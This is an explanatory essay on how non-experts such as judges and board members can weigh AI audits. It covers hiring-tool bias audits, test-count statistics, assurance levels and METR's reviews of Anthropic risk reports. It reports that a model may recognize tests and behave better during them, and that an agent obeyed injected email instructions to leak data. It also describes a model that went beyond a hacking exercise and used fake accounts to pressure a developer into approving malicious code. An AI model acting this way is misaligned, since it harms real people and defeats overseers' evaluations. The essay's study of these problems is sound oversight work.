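Few overseers can place engineers inside an AI company, so most will have to rely on someone else's report. To use an AI audit sensibly, a judge or board member needs some arithmetic and a clear idea of what the auditor examined, but does not need to be able to repeat the tests. Deciding whether the tests were good enough is harder, and even specialists disagree about it for the most capable models.

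### How accountants use specialists

Financial auditors often depend on work they could not do themselves. An accountant who audits a company with a large pension fund has to check how much the company will owe its retired workers, which depends on how long they will live. The accountant can hire an actuary to help. The international auditing standard ISA 620 requires the accountant to understand the field well enough to decide what the actuary should do and to judge whether the result is adequate for the audit. This includes considering the actuary's competence and objectivity, as well as the data, assumptions and methods. The accountant remains solely responsible for the final opinion.

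In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, sets similar requirements in its standard AS 1210. The accountant needs stronger evidence if the risk of a serious error is high or the specialist is less skilled or less independent.

Accountants have an advantage here, because they hire actuaries every year and their profession has had a long time to agree on methods. AI auditing is much less settled. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe a field without standard tools or measures, in which developers often treat documentation as optional. Even so, the accounting standards translate fairly easily into five questions about an AI audit:

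1. Scope: which version of the system did the auditor examine, with which safeguards and tools, and what did the auditor leave out?
2. Access: what could the auditor see, who chose it, and did the company refuse anything?
3. Method: what did the auditor do, and what result would have counted as a failure?
4. Assumptions: what has to be true for the results to hold in real use?
5. Independence: who chose and paid the auditor, and could the company edit the report or stop its publication?

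### A hiring tool that passes and then fails

Suppose an employer uses software to select applicants for interview. The software selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A (30%) and 100 of 400 from group B (25%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.83. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, so the tool passes this four-fifths guideline. The guideline is a rule of thumb rather than the legal definition of discrimination.

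Another 200 people applied without stating their group, and the software selected 20 of them. The auditor left them out of the calculation. The result depends on who they were:

| Where the 200 applicants belong | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.83 |
| All in group A | 320 of 1,200 (26.7%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.94 |
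| Half in each, with 10 selected from each half | 310 of 1,100 (28.2%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 0.78 |
| All in group B | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0.67 |

The tool fails if all the missing applicants belong to group B or if they are evenly split. Knowing how the software works would not help an official decide which row is true. The official needs to notice that 200 applicants are missing and ask the auditor to publish the worst case beside the headline figure.

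Gaps like this are common in the bias audits of hiring software that New York City law requires employers to publish. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest.

The researchers then calculated how low each published ratio could go if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected every one of them. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. For the imaginary tool above, the same method gives 0.56, which is lower than the 0.67 in the table because the method ignores the 20 people the software selected. The researchers accept that their worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants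 had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many audits whose reassuring results may depend on who declined to fill in a form.

Gerchick and colleagues also found problems with the data that auditors did use. New York lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not measure how the tool treats anyone. A reader could discover this by asking where the scores came from.

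Some of the mistakes were visible in the results. The law defines the ratio as each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had picked a different group for comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

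### Three hundred tests without a failure

As with the hospital's prescription agent, a perfect score on a safety test does not rule out rare failures. Suppose an auditor gives an AI agent 300 tasks in which it could reveal a customer's private data. It never does, and the company advertises a perfect score.

If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of passing each test and a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. An agent that fails 1% of the time would leak data 10,000 times in a million uses. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

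This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so bringing it down to one failure in a million would take about three million tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent of each other. If the auditor wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too. In the worst case, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as ten, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 26%.

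The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real tasks involve an email with a hidden instruction to send data to a stranger, and the agent obeys 40% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the supposed upper limit. If the auditor never included such an email, the agent could still get a perfect score. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a result under one kind of disturbance does not carry over to others. An image recognition system that can handle grainy pictures may still fail in fog. The paper adds that results can go out of date once the system is in use, because the model, the data or the conditions change.

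### When the model may recognize the test

The upper limit is also valid only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that detects tests and behaves better during them could pass three million and still fail regularly afterwards. More tests of the same kind would not reveal those failures.

A recent British test shows how hard this is to assess. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve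 malicious code. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on and had tested the model without the safeguards on Anthropic's general release models, so the nine failures are evidence about the model in that setup rather than the product most customers use.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Both organizations employ specialists and had studied the incident closely. If they cannot agree, a judge should not try to settle the matter by counting successful tests. The judge could more usefully ask how the testers looked for signs of awareness, such as whether they checked the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, and whether they checked if its behaviour changed when the test was more realistic.

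### Levels of assurance

Readers could interpret audits more easily if auditors said how deeply they had looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The paper also gives cost estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
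|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and some company information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and some of the model's internal workings | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
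| 3. High | Several years; full access, including the weights | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

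Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third was very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible.

The levels help a lay reader because similar conclusions can mean very different things. A level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company might shorten this to "independent auditors found our AI safe". But a level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and looks mainly at one system. The company may be running a more dangerous model internally, or change a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they change.

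They also expect an audit team to have deep knowledge of AI testing, safety, security and company governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Few organizations have all of that, so a lead auditor would hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report. The lead auditor would then rely on some work that they could not do themselves, much as the accountant does with the actuary.

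A company may also refuse to show the auditor something. Under ISA 705 and the US standard AS 3105, an accountant who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues cite both standards but go somewhat further. They want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company has no good reason for refusing. Either rule would help a lay reader, who otherwise cannot tell whether an auditor found no problems or was not allowed to look.

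Many of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits. That makes the proposal's list of what each kind of audit would miss more persuasive, because it describes the limits of their own product.

### What test reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard summary to accompany the results of an AI evaluation. An audit card would state who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

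To see how much of this information was already public, the researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, written by developers or outside testers between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each item 2 points for a thorough account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the reports had examined (1.25), and much lower for assumptions (0.56), access (0.35), and selection and payment (0.15).

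These scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that admitted and justified having no outside review would have earned full marks for that item. Still, the reports were unfortunately least informative about the points that non-experts are best able to assess. A board member may struggle to judge a testing method, but can easily understand that the company chose the auditor or allowed only a week of access.

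Some recent reports disclose more. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it disclosed that the agreement was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the report, and that METR had ten business days to query the model (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models. A reader who has never seen a benchmark can tell from this that the assessment was quick and depended heavily on the company.

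METR's reports also show why it helps to ask what result would have counted as bad news. In June, METR (2026) ran the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to reveal one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Someone who read only the conclusion might think the tests had established it.

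### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long assessment of the dangers posed by the company's own models. One section covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. The report also included a review by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model, so the review was not independent.

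In October, three METR researchers published their own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

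An official relying on METR's review needs to know why METR agreed with Anthropic, because the reason determines how long the conclusion holds. If the risk was low because safeguards were effective, the conclusion might hold for a somewhat more capable model, but if it was low because the model's ability was limited, each new model weakens the conclusion. By the time the review appeared, METR had already evaluated the newer Mythos 5.1.

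The review also shows how much can depend on evidence the public never sees. METR's researchers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled engineer who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. METR could not show readers the examples, but it could tell them that the examples made the monitoring look weaker, and a lay reader can use that information.

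The terms of the review were fairly restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR also seems to have been willing to criticize the company, because in May METR (2026) had found that a different section of Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a developer's power to veto matters even when it doesn't use it on a particular review, because the public may see a favourable selection of reviews and have no way of knowing.

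Anthropic soon gave METR much better access. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that from mid-October six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Two assessments based on wider access followed on 5 November. In one, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

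METR's better access did not give everyone else more evidence. The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. That is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, especially since METR thought much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation. A government could reduce this problem by having a second specialist read the full version.

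### Should courts defer to audits?

Judges who review government decisions have often deferred to the agency's expertise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that this will not work when agencies use AI to decide matters such as disability benefits. An agency official may not know why the system rejected a claim, and could give the court a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause. Caputo, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that courts defer to audits instead.

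Under this proposal, an agency would keep a file on each important AI system, recording what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, how the agency monitors it, and every significant change. The agency would also need independent verification that it had met the auditing standards. A court would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable if it had done all this, and would be more sceptical if it had not.

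A person who lost benefits could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the auditors missed, but not simply by claiming that AI is untrustworthy. This approach resembles Judge Bazelon's preference for reviewing procedure, except that an auditor would also examine the technology. Caputo argues that the approach would suit judges, who cannot tell whether an air pollution model uses the right settings but can check whether the agency tested and monitored it properly.

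The proposal gives agencies a reason to test their systems before someone sues, and one audit could serve thousands of similar decisions. It also gives a judge something concrete to check. Caputo gives the example of a system trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID cases badly. A judge with no technical training can see that the audit was done before long COVID appeared.

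### A rigorous audit or a formal one

A lay court may not be able to tell a rigorous audit from one that only looks rigorous. Caputo largely concedes this, writing that courts cannot verify that the documentation is accurate or that the agency's procedures are adequate. He would leave those checks to auditors inside the agency, outside government bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and, for the most important systems, a central office.

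If a city agency had defended its hiring software with the New York audit based on random scores, a judge who checked only for an auditor, a recent date and a table of ratios would have deferred to a meaningless document. An opponent with an expert could have exposed it, but rejected job applicants, like the driver who challenged New Jersey's new breath analyser, may be unable to pay for one.

But a judge can detect some empty audits without expert help. The judge can ask where the data came from, how many cases the auditor excluded, whether the auditor or the agency chose the tests, and whether the auditor has ever failed a system. A clerk could calculate the upper limit on the failure rate in a minute. These checks would have caught the random scores and the auditor who never failed anyone.

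Checking the number of tests, the auditor's independence and the documents would not reveal that an honest auditor lacked the necessary skill. An auditor who does not know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities will truthfully report that none appeared, and only another specialist is likely to notice that the tests were too easy. A judge who has reason to doubt an important audit could appoint an expert under Rule 706 to review it, which should be quicker than having the expert examine the whole system.

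Checking auditors one lawsuit at a time would be expensive, so Brundage and colleagues want an organization that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from incompetent auditors. Judges would then have to trust this organization, but that is easier than assessing each auditor themselves. An organization that sees hundreds of audits can compare them and record which approved systems later caused harm, and a judge can understand that record. The accounting precedent is also a warning, because Congress created the Board only after scandals at Enron and other companies whose auditors had approved their accounts.

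In the meantime, courts could make the presumption stronger the more the auditor could check. An auditor at the first level mostly believes what the company says, so a judge who defers to that audit is in effect deferring to the company. Likewise, a judge who defers to an audit by an agency's own staff is deferring to the agency. A judge has much better reason to defer to an auditor who chose the tests, reran some of the agency's own tests and could publish the results without the agency's permission.
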